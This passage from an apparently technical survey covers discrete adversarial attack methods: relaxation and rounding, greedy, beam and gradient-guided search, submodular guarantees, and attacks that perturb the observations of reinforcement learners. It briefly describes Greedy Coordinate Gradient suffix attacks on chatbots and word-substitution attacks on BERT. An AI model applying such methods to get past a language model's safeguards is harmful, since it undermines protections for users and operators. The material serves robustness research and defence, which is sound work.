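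The peak at 0.5 illustrates what can happen when a network receives inputs that never occur in training, such as half an action. Henaff and colleagues added noise to the actions when they trained their planning network, which made planning much more accurate. In their task, an agent crosses a map to reach a goal, moving north, south, east or west around obstacles. With the noise, the planner's accuracy was 94.0% on 8-by-8 maps and 66.4% on 16-by-16 maps. Without it, accuracy fell to 25.6% and 7.8%, because the optimised actions resembled nothing in the training data and the network predicted far too high a reward for them. Henaff and colleagues liken this to an adversarial example. An attacker who plans through a learned model of the environment could fool that model instead of the victim.

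An objective can mislead in the same way without any network. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*, tested this on the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph that all have edges to one another. They replaced every fraction x in a relaxed objective that worked well with sin(9πx/2). This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so every discrete choice keeps its correct value, but the function oscillates in between, so 1/9 counts as 1 and 8/9 counts as 0. The solutions got worse even though the values at the vertices were still correct. The average ratio of the solution found to the best possible one fell from 0.926 to 0.768 on graphs from Twitter, and from 0.787 to 0.702 on synthetic graphs.

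### Small steps and whole flips

The slope in example A is misleading for a different reason. It is accurate only for tiny steps, and the attacker makes a full flip. Starting from s = 0, a step of size t gains 4t − 4t², while extrapolating the slope gives 4t. A step of 0.01 gains 0.0396, which is 1% less than the extrapolation, and a step of 0.1 gains 0.36, which is 10% less. The full flip, t = 1, gains nothing, instead of 4.

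*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that flipping edges according to the gradient is not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective, and that a careful choice of learning rate would control the error if the edges were continuous. *EvA* (2025) adds that even an accurate gradient accounts for only one edge flip at a time. Two flips that each raise the victim's loss alone may lower it when made together. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) finds that gradients can also be noisy, fluctuating between altered versions of a graph that have the same meaning.

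For a single flip, the attacker can remove the error by averaging the slope from s = 0 to s = 1, because the average slope equals g(1) − g(0). In example A, the slope falls steadily from 4 to −4, so it averages 0, the correct answer. The average takes several backward passes to estimate, though, and it does not account for other flips the attacker makes at the same time.

### When the budget forbids the best combination

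In example B the relaxed objective is reasonable and the budget causes the trouble. Two changes, a and b, have the joint gain

f = 4ab + 0.3a + 0.2b,

and the attacker may make only one of them. Change a alone gains 0.3, change b alone gains 0.2, and both together would gain 4.5. The point (0.5, 0.5) satisfies a + b ≤ 1 and scores 1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.25. That is within 0.001 of the relaxed optimum, so the integrality gap is about 0.95.

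The score of 1.25 is the average gain when the attacker makes each change independently with probability 0.5, since the four equally likely outcomes gain 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 4.5. Almost all of this average comes from the quarter of draws that include both changes and break the budget. The permitted draws average only 0.17. Keeping the best permitted draw out of 20 would almost certainly return change a, so in this case the rounding loss is zero.

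A gap can lead to a rounding loss when there is a third option. Suppose a third change, c, gains 1 regardless of the other two, and the budget is still one change. The relaxed optimum stays near (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the gain there is 1.25 and c gains only 1. Rounding to the largest value then gains at most 0.3, although choosing c would have gained 1. Random draws don't help either, because c has a probability of zero.

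An optimiser that does worse on the relaxed problem can return a better attack. Starting from zero, projected gradient ascent with a step size of 1 reaches the local maximum at c = 1 in two steps and stays there, while very small steps lead to the relaxed optimum. The larger steps leave an optimisation error of 0.25 but return the best discrete choice.

### When rounding loses nothing

Under two conditions the attacker can return to a vertex without any loss: the relaxed objective is the average gain under independent draws, and there is no budget. Let F(p) be the average gain when the attacker makes each change i independently with probability pᵢ. At a vertex nothing is random, so F equals f there. For any change i, the average splits into the draws that include it and the draws that do not:

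F(p) = pᵢ · F(p with pᵢ = 1) + (1 − pᵢ) · F(p with pᵢ = 0).

F(p) is thus a weighted average of two values, so at least one of them is no smaller than F(p). The attacker sets pᵢ to 1 or 0, whichever gives the larger value, and moves on to the next change. After n such steps, every coordinate is 0 or 1, and F has not decreased at any step.

If this procedure starts from the relaxed optimum, it returns a discrete choice of equal value, so the integrality gap and the rounding loss are both zero. From any other starting point, it guarantees only a choice that is no worse than that point, and a better one may exist.

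In example B without the budget, the value at (0.5, 0.5) is 1.25. Including a raises it to 2.4, and excluding a lowers it to 0.1, so the attacker includes a. Including b then raises it to 4.5, the best possible value. In example A, the average gain is 0 for every s, because both real choices gain 0. Replacing 4s(1 − s) with this average removes the false peak.

Computer scientists call this procedure the method of conditional expectation. Karalias and Loukas explain it with the maximum cut problem, which involves dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Assigning each node by a coin flip puts half of the edges between the groups on average, so fixing the nodes one at a time with this method puts at least half there. Karalias and Loukas replace the coin flips with probabilities from a neural network, trained on many graphs to make the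 expected loss low.

Every objective f on discrete choices has such an average, known as its multilinear extension. Wang and colleagues write it as a sum of the values of f over all 2ⁿ choices, each weighted by the probability of that choice. With 20 possible changes the sum has about a million terms, and for the edges of a large graph it has too many to compute. The average is easy to compute only if f has a simple structure. If f is a sum of products of distinct variables, as in example B, the attacker replaces each variable with its probability.

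Wang and colleagues also show that the relaxed objective need not be an average. For an attacker who maximises, convexity in each coordinate with the others fixed is enough; Wang and colleagues minimise, so they require concavity. A convex curve over an interval is highest at one of its ends, so fixing coordinates one at a time still never lowers the value. The curve in example A bends the other way and is highest in the middle.

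### What a network computes instead

An attacker who feeds fractions to a network gets the output for an average input, which generally differs from the average output over real inputs. For example, a unit that computes max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both changes are present and 0 otherwise. If both fractions are 0.5, the unit outputs 0. If each change is instead made independently with probability 0.5, both are present a quarter of the time, so the average output is 0.25.

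Graph networks have a further source of error. In a graph convolutional network with two layers, information can travel along an edge and back, which squares the edge's weight. A weight of 0.5 then contributes 0.25, whereas an edge that is present in half the draws contributes 0.5 on average. Later layers combine many such errors with positive and negative weights, so the final output can be too high or too low.

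The attacker can estimate the true average by drawing discrete inputs. In their attack on text, Hou and colleagues draw 20 discrete versions of the sentence at every step and update the fractions using the average of the gradients at those versions. In tests without restarts against the language model BERT, omitting the draws lowered the success rate by 6.5 to 14.6 percentage points across five datasets. On movie reviews, it fell from 90.3% to 78.3%. As with the straight-through estimator, the draws keep mixtures out of the network, but the finite-step error remains.

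When fixing coordinates one at a time, the attacker can also estimate the averages from draws instead of computing them exactly, but this can take many evaluations. With 1,000 possible changes and 20 draws for each of the two averages per change, the attacker needs 40,000 evaluations. These take under seven minutes if each evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but about four weeks if each requires a minute of training. The estimates are also noisy, so the attacker can fix a coordinate at the worse value.

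### Objectives designed to round well

Wang and colleagues train a network whose structure satisfies the condition for lossless rounding, instead of estimating averages for an arbitrary network. The method is meant for problems such as circuit design, where evaluating the real objective once can take hours and a learned stand-in is necessary anyway. In one version, the network assigns a coefficient to every node and every pair of neighbouring nodes, and the objective is a weighted sum that is linear in each coordinate. A more flexible version passes several such sums through another operation that keeps the objective concave in each coordinate, as the rounding condition requires for minimisation.

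One test used a 4-by-4 grid of pictures, each showing a two-digit number. The edge between two neighbouring pictures had a weight equal to the product of their numbers, and the network had to learn these edge weights from examples. The edge covering task was to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that touches every picture. In the matching task, every picture had to belong to exactly one selected edge. In the table, "One at a time" means fixing the coordinates in sequence.

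| Relaxed objective and training | Rounding | Covering cost | Matching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, plain relaxation | One at a time | 68.52 | 429.12 |
| Unrestricted, Gumbel-softmax | 120 random draws | 63.36 | Almost no valid draws |
| Unrestricted, Gumbel-softmax | One at a time | 46.91 | 429.39 |
| Concave in each coordinate | One at a time | 49.59 | 422.47 |
| Linear in each coordinate | One at a time | 44.55 | 418.96 |
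| Best possible choice | – | 42.69 | 416.01 |

The two Gumbel-softmax rows differ only in the rounding method. Replacing random draws with sequential rounding cut the covering cost from 63.36 to 46.91, removing about 80% of the excess over the best possible choice. The linear version of the restricted objective helped further, but on the covering task the concave version did worse than Gumbel-softmax with sequential rounding.

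The linear version suited this test because the true objective is a plain sum over edges. In circuit design, each operation goes to one of two kinds of hardware, and the choices interact in complicated ways. The linear version predicted hardware use so poorly there that Wang and colleagues left it out of their comparison, in which the concave version had the best average rank of five methods. The rounding guarantee applies to the learned objective, so any error in that objective carries over to the real one. An attacker who trains a substitute for the victim could impose the same structure, but would face the same trade-off between accuracy and safe rounding.

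*Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Needs Meta-Learning* (2023) keeps the condition on each coordinate and adds meta-learning, which generally means training a model to adapt quickly to new problems.

### Rounding within a budget

Fixing one coordinate at a time can exceed a budget, as example B shows. Karalias and Loukas handle constraints with a penalty, which for an attacker who maximises means subtracting β times the probability of breaking the budget. In example B that probability is ab, so with β = 5 the objective becomes

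−ab + 0.3a + 0.2b.

The point (0.5, 0.5) now scores 0, and making both changes scores −0.5. Since sequential rounding never lowers the score, an attacker who starts at (0.5, 0.5) must end within the budget, but the result depends on the order of rounding. If the attacker rounds a first, a is excluded because including it would lower the score to −0.1, and the attacker ends with b and a gain of 0.2. Rounding b first leads to a and a gain of 0.3.

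For a limit on a sum, Karalias and Loukas also offer a method without a penalty. They rescale the probabilities so that the expected total lies in the middle of the permitted range. Sequential rounding can then guarantee either the value or the constraint, but not both. A random draw may achieve both, and they prove a lower limit on the chance that it does. If t is the probability of a good enough value and each of n possible changes counts as 1, the limit is

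t − 2 exp(−R²/2n),

where R is the width of the permitted range. With 1,000 possible changes and a range from 0 to 20, the subtracted term is about 1.6, so the formula guarantees nothing. With a range from 0 to 100, the term is only 0.013. The method is thus of little use to an attacker with a tight budget and many candidates. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) extends the approach of Karalias and Loukas to limits on the number of selected items and to several other common constraints.

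Pipage rounding keeps the attack within budget by changing two coordinates at once. The attacker raises one fraction and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged, until at least one of them reaches 0 or 1. For instance, one step takes (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0) to either (1, 1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1, 0). If a single fraction remains, the attacker can round it in either direction without exceeding a whole-number budget.

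The swaps do not lower the relaxed objective if it is convex in t, because a convex curve is at least as high at one of its ends as at any point in between. *A Framework for Cost-Preserving Rounding with Applications to Laminar Thin Trees* (2026) likewise states that, for minimisation, one of the two directions never raises the cost if the objective is concave along every swap.

For objectives with two-way interactions, the attacker can check the condition from the signs of the interaction coefficients. A swap turns a term m·ab into m(a + t)(b − t), whose t² coefficient is −m. The curve is convex if m is zero or negative, meaning the changes overlap rather than reinforce each other. In example B, m is 4, and both swaps from (0.5, 0.5) lower the value, from 1.25 to 0.3 or 0.2. If the interaction were −0.2ab, (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.2, and the swap towards a would raise the value to 0.3.

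The general form of this condition is submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that a change adds less when the attacker has already made others. The survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) proves that the multilinear extension of every submodular function is convex along swaps. *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization* (2025) gives a variant of pipage rounding for cases where changes use different amounts of the budget.

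Pipage rounding repeatedly evaluates the average gain to choose the direction of each swap. Swap rounding, which *Dependent Randomized Rounding for Matroid Polytopes and Applications* (2009) introduced, chooses at random instead. It writes the fractional point as a weighted average of permitted sets and randomly merges these sets step by step. The result always respects the budget and includes each change with probability equal to its fraction. *Submodular Maximization via Taylor Series Approximation* (2021) notes that the method needs no evaluations of the objective, but its guarantee holds only on average. For a budget of k changes, *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) gives a version whose running time is proportional to nk log n.

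Attack objectives often violate diminishing returns. Suppose a classifier errs only after the attacker replaces two particular words. Each replacement alone gains nothing, but together they gain 1, so the changes reinforce each other as in example B. The attacker can still use swap rounding to generate candidates that respect the budget and test each on the victim, but the candidates' average gain may be far below the relaxed value.

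## Searching without relaxation

An attacker who tests only discrete choices has no integrality gap or rounding loss, but must decide which choices to test. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has about 7 × 10²⁰ altered versions, far too many to test them all. Search methods differ in how many evaluations of the learner they require and in which combinations they tend to miss.

### Greedy search and rankings

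Greedy search tests every candidate change, makes the one that helps most, and then tests each remaining candidate in combination with the changes already made. It stops when the budget runs out, the attack succeeds or no change helps. With n candidates and a budget of k changes, this takes at most nk evaluations. Choosing 10 label flips out of 1,000 takes 9,955 evaluations, which last under two minutes at a hundredth of a second each, but about a week if each requires a minute of training.

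A ranking heuristic scores every candidate once and makes the k changes with the highest scores. If the score is the gain from making the change alone, the ranking takes n evaluations. Other scores require no evaluations. For example, Wu and colleagues used similarity to the target outcome to choose which preferences to flip.

Word importance ranking is a common compromise in text attacks. The attacker deletes or masks each word in turn and ranks the positions by how much the classifier's confidence drops. Then, in that order, the attacker tests every substitute at each position and keeps the best. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls a version of this method Greedy Attack, although the attack ranks the positions only once. For a text of 108 words, five replacements and a dictionary of 500 common words, it takes 108 + 5 · 500 = 2,608 evaluations. Full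 greedy search over the same options would take 265,000.

### Random, beam and evolutionary search

Random search can take very little compute. The method in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) visits the words of a text in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it only if the objective improves. One pass takes at most one evaluation per word. A second version makes further passes until the label flips or the attacker runs out of attempts.

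Beam search extends greedy search by keeping the b best sets of changes after each round instead of one. It then tries every possible further change to each set and again keeps the b best results. A change that ranked second in the first round can therefore still end up in the final attack, but the search takes about b times as much computation as greedy search.

Evolutionary methods keep a population of attacks. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tested a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 altered versions of a text. To produce a new version, the algorithm picks two parents, favouring those that fool the classifier most, and combines their words. It then replaces the word at a random position in the child with the best substitute. The best version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the search ends after 20 generations if no version has fooled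 the classifier. Particle swarm optimisation, a related method, mixes each version with its own best earlier form and with the best version in the population.

### Gradient-guided search

Gradients can also speed up a search over discrete choices. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) represents each character of a text as a list of zeros with a single 1. The gradient of the loss at that text has an entry for every possible character at every position. To estimate how much replacing a character would change the loss, *HotFlip* subtracts the old character's entry from the new character's entry. If the new entry is 0.7 and the old entry is −0.1, the replacement should raise the loss by about 0.8. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for all possible replacements.

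HotFlip uses beam search to choose several replacements, adding up their estimates. With a beam of 10 and five replacements, it needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. If the same search tested every replacement exactly, it would take up to 700,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70.

The estimates contain the finite-step error that affects any whole flip, so later methods use the gradient only to make a shortlist. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts that elicit knowledge stored in a language model. This is not an attack, but the search has the same form. Each step takes the 10 or 100 tokens with the best estimates for one position, tests each with a forward pass, and keeps the best. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (Zou and colleagues, 2023) makes a shortlist for every position in a suffix attached to a chatbot request and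 tests a random sample of the shortlisted replacements. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) avoids the backward pass in this method by predicting the gradient. The prediction can be inexact because the attacker still uses the true loss to choose the replacement.

In poisoning, even testing a shortlist may take too much computation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a defensive use, in which a developer alters a model's reasoning traces so that a student model trained on them learns less. One of its methods repeatedly makes the replacement with the highest HotFlip estimate. Testing each replacement exactly would require training a student.

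Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how informative the gradient's estimates are in a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. Among tokens drawn from the 1,024 with the best estimates, those near the top of the ranking were only slightly more likely to help than those near the bottom, though the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates helped more often. The gradient seems more useful for discarding poor candidates than for choosing between good ones, which supports testing the shortlist.

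The table gives approximate upper limits on the computation needed to attack a text of W = 20 words, with T = 10 substitutes per word and at most k = 5 changes.

| Method | Evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, one pass | W | 20 |
| Word importance ranking | W + kT | 70 |
| Gradient-guided search, shortlist of 30 | 30k, plus k gradient passes | 150, plus 5 |
| Ranking of all single changes | WT | 200 |
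| Greedy search | kWT | 1,000 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 8kWT | 8,000 |
| Genetic algorithm, 60 versions, 20 generations | 60 · 20 · T | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm, 60 versions, 20 rounds | 60 · 20 · WT | 240,000 |

If the attacker may change every word, k equals W, and the cost of greedy search grows with the square of the text's length.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the attacker's best possible gain if the gain is monotone and submodular. It is monotone if an extra change never lowers it. It is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra change never adds more to a larger set of changes than to a smaller set contained in it.

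For example, suppose an attacker wants to reach as many of six customers as possible with two fake accounts. Account A reaches customers 2 to 5, account B customers 1 to 3, and account C customers 4 to 6. The number of customers reached is monotone, because a new account takes no customers away. It is also submodular, because customers whom an earlier account already reaches are not counted again. C adds three customers on its own but only one after A. Greedy search takes A first and ends with five customers, while B and C together reach all six.

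The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let F be the best value for k changes, counting the gain from no changes as 0, and let S be the set that greedy search has built so far. Adding all k changes of the best set to S would bring the value to at least F. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of them separately to S sum to at least F − f(S), so at least one of them gains (F − f(S))/k or more. Greedy search gains at least as much, which means that every round cuts the shortfall to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous size. After k rounds it has reached at least

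1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the best value. This is 75% for two changes and about 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Submodularity also saves evaluations. The gain from a change can only shrink as the set of chosen changes grows, so its gain in an earlier round is an upper bound on its current gain. The attacker can skip every change whose bound is below the best gain found so far in the current round.

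Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, state two results about when attacks on text have this property. They define the gain of a set of positions as the best result from replacing any, all or none of the words at those positions. This definition makes the gain monotone, but computing it exactly requires trying every combination of substitutes at those positions.

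The first result is for a simplified convolutional network. Each filter scores windows of neighbouring words, the network keeps each filter's highest score, and the output is a weighted sum of these maxima. Lei and colleagues require that windows do not overlap, output weights are non-negative, and no permitted substitute lowers any filter's score. Trained networks usually have both positive and negative weights, and most have overlapping windows.

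These conditions are strict, but they do not seem to be enough when a window contains several words. Suppose a filter scores one window 0 and another 1.5, and two substitutions in the first window would each raise its score by 1. After either substitution alone, the maximum is still 1.5, but after both it is 2. The second substitution adds more than the first, which violates submodularity. The argument works if each window contains a single word with a single substitute.

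Their second result is for a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. For the theorem to apply, the memory must be a single number, the weights on it must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that equal increases in its input have less and less effect. The common activation max(0, x) is not concave. The theorem also does not apply to the recurrent classifier that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments, because it had 512 memory units.

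Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. In their tests, greedy search usually came within a few percentage points of beam search. This is weak evidence, since beam search can also miss changes that reinforce each other.

### A pair that greedy search misses

Adding a third change to example B and allowing two changes gives

f = 4ab + 0.3a + 0.2b + c.

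In the first round, *a* gains 0.3, *b* gains 0.2 and *c* gains 1, so greedy search takes *c*. In the second round it takes *a* and ends with 1.3. The best pair is *a* and *b*, which gains 4.5. The objective is monotone but not submodular, because *b* adds 0.2 on its own and 4.2 after *a*. Greedy search reaches 29% of the best value here, and a larger interaction between *a* and *b* would lower this share towards zero.

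At the fractional point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (2.3, 2.2, 1), and its two largest entries are those for the best pair, a and b. Half of b is present there, so the slope for a includes half of the interaction between a and b. Even from (0, 0, 0), projected gradient ascent with a step size of 1 reaches the pair, (1, 1, 0), in four steps. Gradient-guided search misses the pair because it computes gradients only at real choices. At (0, 0, 0) the gradient is (0.3, 0.2, 1), so the search picks c first and then a.

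The relaxation has this advantage only while a and b both have enough weight. The slope for a exceeds the slope for c when b is above 0.175, and the slope for b exceeds it when a is above 0.2. Suppose there are ten changes like c, each worth 1, and the attacker spreads the budget of two equally over all twelve changes. Each change then has a weight of about 0.17, so the slopes for a and b are 0.97 and 0.87, both below 1, and the relaxed attack moves away from the best pair. Random starting points would give it more chances to find that pair. Relaxation can also respond to an interaction that the attacker can't use, as it did when the budget was one.

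Beam search can also find the pair. A beam of width two keeps c and a after the first round and tests a with b in the second. Alternatively, the attacker can finish the greedy search and then test swaps, since replacing c with b in the final set raises the gain from 1.3 to 4.5. Both methods can fail when there are more changes like c. With ten of them, a beam of width eight drops both a and b in the first round. Greedy search ends with two of the ten, for a gain of 2, and swapping in only a or only b would lower that gain.

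To account for interactions between substitutions, Lei and colleagues select five words at a time by gradient size and try every combination of substitutes for them. With three substitutes per word and the option of leaving each word unchanged, each round has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The search can find pairs of substitutions that only work together, provided it selects both positions.

### When a ranking is enough

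Ranking single changes by score and taking the top k gives the best set of k changes when their effects add up exactly, and close to the best when they nearly do. Suppose that for every set of k changes, the true gain differs from the sum of the scores by at most ε. The top k have the highest sum of scores, so their gain is at most 2ε below the best. For example, if the best set gains 5 and ε is 0.1, the top k gain at least 4.8.

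The scores only need to put the right changes at the top, so their sizes can be wrong. Misordering two changes of nearly equal value also does little harm. A simple rule that never queries the learner can therefore match a search that takes much more compute, if it happens to order the changes well.

Overlap between changes is a common reason for a ranking to fail. Suppose two fake accounts each reach the same four customers and a third reaches three others. A ranking selects the first two and reaches four customers. Greedy search tests the second account in combination with the first, where it adds no customers, so it selects the third instead and reaches seven. Both methods can fail when changes reinforce each other, as a and b do.

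Ranking changes by the gradient adds a further approximation. Lei and colleagues prove that when the classifier is replaced by its linear approximation, the gains from separate changes add up, so the top-ranked changes solve the approximate problem exactly. But the embeddings of synonyms can be far apart, which can make the linear approximation inaccurate. In their tests on a convolutional news classifier, with up to 20% of words replaced, this kind of gradient method succeeded on 12.8% of articles, compared with 28.4% for greedy search and 45.4% for their combined method.

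### Comparing methods fairly

A method can appear better only because it made more queries. Yoo and colleagues found that particle swarm optimisation had, on average, a success rate 1.2% higher than beam search with a width of eight, but it made 6.3 times as many queries, leaving out one outlier. Which method does best can also depend on the query limit. On both sets of reviews they tested, word importance ranking did well within the first few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it with more queries. Testing at a single limit would have hidden this, so it is better to report success over a range of limits. Yoo and colleagues' query averages also need care because they cover only successful attacks, leaving out queries made on texts that a method never manages to attack.

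In a comparison of search methods, all methods should choose from the same candidates and make the same number of changes. Yoo and colleagues criticise earlier work that combined a new search algorithm with looser rules for valid substitutes, because the looser rules alone can raise the success rate. Very strict rules can hide differences between methods. Berger and colleagues found that under one common similarity threshold a word has only 0.72 permitted substitutes on average, so different methods give similar results. Without the rules, their random search with repeated passes fooled a movie-review classifier 98.7% of the time with about 16 queries, while greedy search always succeeded but needed about 1,100. However, random search changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. An attacker would therefore prefer random search when queries are limited and greedy search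 when few words can be changed.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tune each attack until it lowers the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, such as 80%, and then compare how fluent the altered texts are and how well they keep the original meaning. Researchers can likewise fix a success rate and compare how many changes or evaluations each method needs to reach it.

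Comparisons with gradient methods also need a common unit of computation. A forward and backward pass together usually take about as long as three forward passes, so 100 gradient steps correspond to roughly 300 evaluations. If the relaxed attack also averages over 20 random draws at each step, the total is about 6,000 evaluations. In poisoning, running time or total computation is often the better measure, because one gradient may require differentiating through a whole training run.

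Tuning and restarts count toward the budget too. A researcher who tries 20 step sizes and temperatures for a relaxed attack, reports the best, and runs greedy search once has given the relaxed attack 20 times its stated budget. Restarts have a similar effect. Cardoso and colleagues note that their gradient-guided search took the best of six independent prompts, while the evolutionary method they compared it with tried variations of much the same prompt. They also found that gradient-guided runs from the same starting prompt often ended far apart, with a median spread of 20% of the highest activation in a reference dataset. If two methods are each run once, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

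Some attacks do most of their computation in advance, during training. Yang, Chen and colleagues also propose Gumbel Attack, which uses Gumbel-softmax to train a network that selects words and their replacements. Once trained, the network can alter a new text without querying the victim. Greedy Attack used 2,608 evaluations per text in the earlier example. If training Gumbel Attack took the equivalent of a million evaluations, it would require less computation overall than Greedy Attack only if the attacker altered more than about 380 texts.

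## Attacks on reinforcement learners with a finite set of actions

A reinforcement learner's policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Many learners estimate these values and take the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, is a neural network that takes an observation, such as a few frames of a video game, and outputs one value per action.

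An attacker can alter the observation the learner receives, the action it sends to the environment, or the reward that comes back. Only the action is a discrete choice for the attacker. The attacker can change pixels and rewards by small amounts, but the learner still picks one action from a finite set, so the attacker's gain changes in jumps.

### Which action to aim for

Suppose a learner in some state has action values of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "stay" and "right", so it moves left. The attacker wants to alter the observation so that the learner does worse. Since picking the top-scoring action provides no gradient, attackers pass the values through a softmax and use the resulting probabilities, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as a surrogate. The attacker must decide which probability to change. The table shows two perturbations that might be within the attacker's budget.

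| Observation | Values the learner computes | Probabilities | Action taken | Its real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Left | 2 |
| Perturbation A | 1, 2, −1 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | Stay | 1 |
| Perturbation B | 1.2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.35, 0.17, 0.47 | Right | 0 |

The last column uses the original values because the attack changes what the learner observes, not the real state. An attacker who minimises the probability of the best action prefers A, which lowers it to 0.26. But B does twice the damage, because A also makes the worst action less likely and the learner ends up with its second choice.

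In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) make this objection to an earlier attack that lowers the best action's probability. They instead minimise −log π(w|s), where w is the action with the lowest value. They prove that this maximises the probability of w, which follows because the logarithm is increasing. This doesn't guarantee that the learner takes w. A third perturbation might change the computed values to 2, 0 and 1, which raises the probability of the worst action from 0.09 to 0.24. The learner still moves left, so the attacker gains nothing.

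To avoid perturbations that improve the surrogate without making the learner's action worse, an attacker can check which action the learner takes. Pattanaik and colleagues tested two attacks that do this. The simpler one draws random perturbations, finds the learner's action for each, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest value in the real state. The other computes the gradient of the surrogate once, tries random step lengths in that direction, and selects among them in the same way. For comparison, they also tested an attack that takes as many gradient steps as the other attacks draw samples and uses the final perturbation without checking the resulting action.

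The attacks targeted DQN-type learners on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Sampling step lengths along the gradient direction did the most damage. Random sampling came second, ahead of the earlier attack on the best action and plain gradient descent, although a gradient step takes more computation than a sample.

Random sampling had an advantage in these tasks because each observation has only four numbers for the cart and two for the car, so a modest number of samples covers the possible perturbations well. This would not be true of an image with thousands of pixels.

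The experiment is also weak evidence that aiming at the worst action works better. The best attack differed from the earlier one both in its objective and in checking the learner's response, and descent on the new objective without the check did poorly. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) later found in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that, against DQN victims in six of seven Atari games, lowering the probability of the best action did more damage than aiming for the lowest value. The perturbations were very small, and a likely explanation is that they could often raise the second-best action above the best but could seldom raise the worst above both.

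### Attacks that plan ahead

Pushing the learner towards its lowest-valued action at every step can be a poor attack, because each action affects which rewards are available later. Suppose a learner can either take a reward of 5 and stop, or enter a room where it chooses between rewards of 10 and 0. Without an attack, it enters the room and takes the 10, so entering has a value of 10. An attacker who aims for the lowest value at each step makes the learner stop with 5. An attacker who plans ahead lets it enter the room and then makes it choose 0.

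Sun and colleagues use examples like this to prove that several common rules can miss the strongest attack. These include lowering the probability of the best action, raising that of the worst, and moving the policy as far as possible from the original.

An attacker can plan ahead by training a second reinforcement learner whose reward is the negative of the victim's. In SA-RL, the direct version of this idea, the second learner outputs the whole perturbation. For an Atari game with four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, it must choose 28,224 numbers at every step.

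Sun and colleagues propose an attack called PA-AD, which divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". If the victim always takes its top-scoring action, each step proceeds as follows:

1. The director, a reinforcement learner, receives the state and picks the action that the victim should take.
2. The actor perturbs the observation, within the budget, to raise the target action's probability as far as possible above that of its strongest rival.
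3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its own policy.

The director has at most 18 actions to choose from, so it can learn by trial and error and needs no fractional actions. The actor uses a gradient only to change pixels, and in the experiments it took one step per frame. When that step fails, the victim takes a different action from the one the director chose, and the director learns from the resulting reward. The director can therefore learn to avoid targets that the actor cannot reach, even though the actor's surrogate contains no information about which targets those are.

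When a victim draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, the director outputs a direction in which to change those probabilities. For example, (−1, 0, 1) moves probability from the first action to the third. The actor then has to push the policy as far as it can in exactly that direction.

Sun and colleagues prove that an attacker can find the strongest attack by considering only these farthest points. When a policy changes along a straight line in one state, its value rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. So if a small change helps the attacker, a larger change in the same direction helps at least as much.

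Requiring an exact direction makes the actor's problem hard, so Sun and colleagues let the actor maximise

‖π(·|s̃) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos(π(·|s̃) − π(·|s), d),

where s̃ is the perturbed observation and d the director's choice. The first term rewards a large change in the policy and the second rewards a change in roughly the right direction. Sun and colleagues call this a relaxation and note that only random victims require it. It loosens a constraint and does not make a discrete choice fractional, since the probabilities were continuous already. The weight λ had little effect: between λ = 0.2 and λ = 5, the victim's average score in Pong stayed between −18 and −20.

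The next table gives average rewards on selected Atari tests, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. A2C, which draws its actions at random, has no network for action values, so the attack that aims for the lowest value does not apply to it.

| Game and victim | No attack | Lower the best action | Same, with ten momentum steps | Aim for the lowest value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
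| Boxing, DQN | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 20 | −13 |
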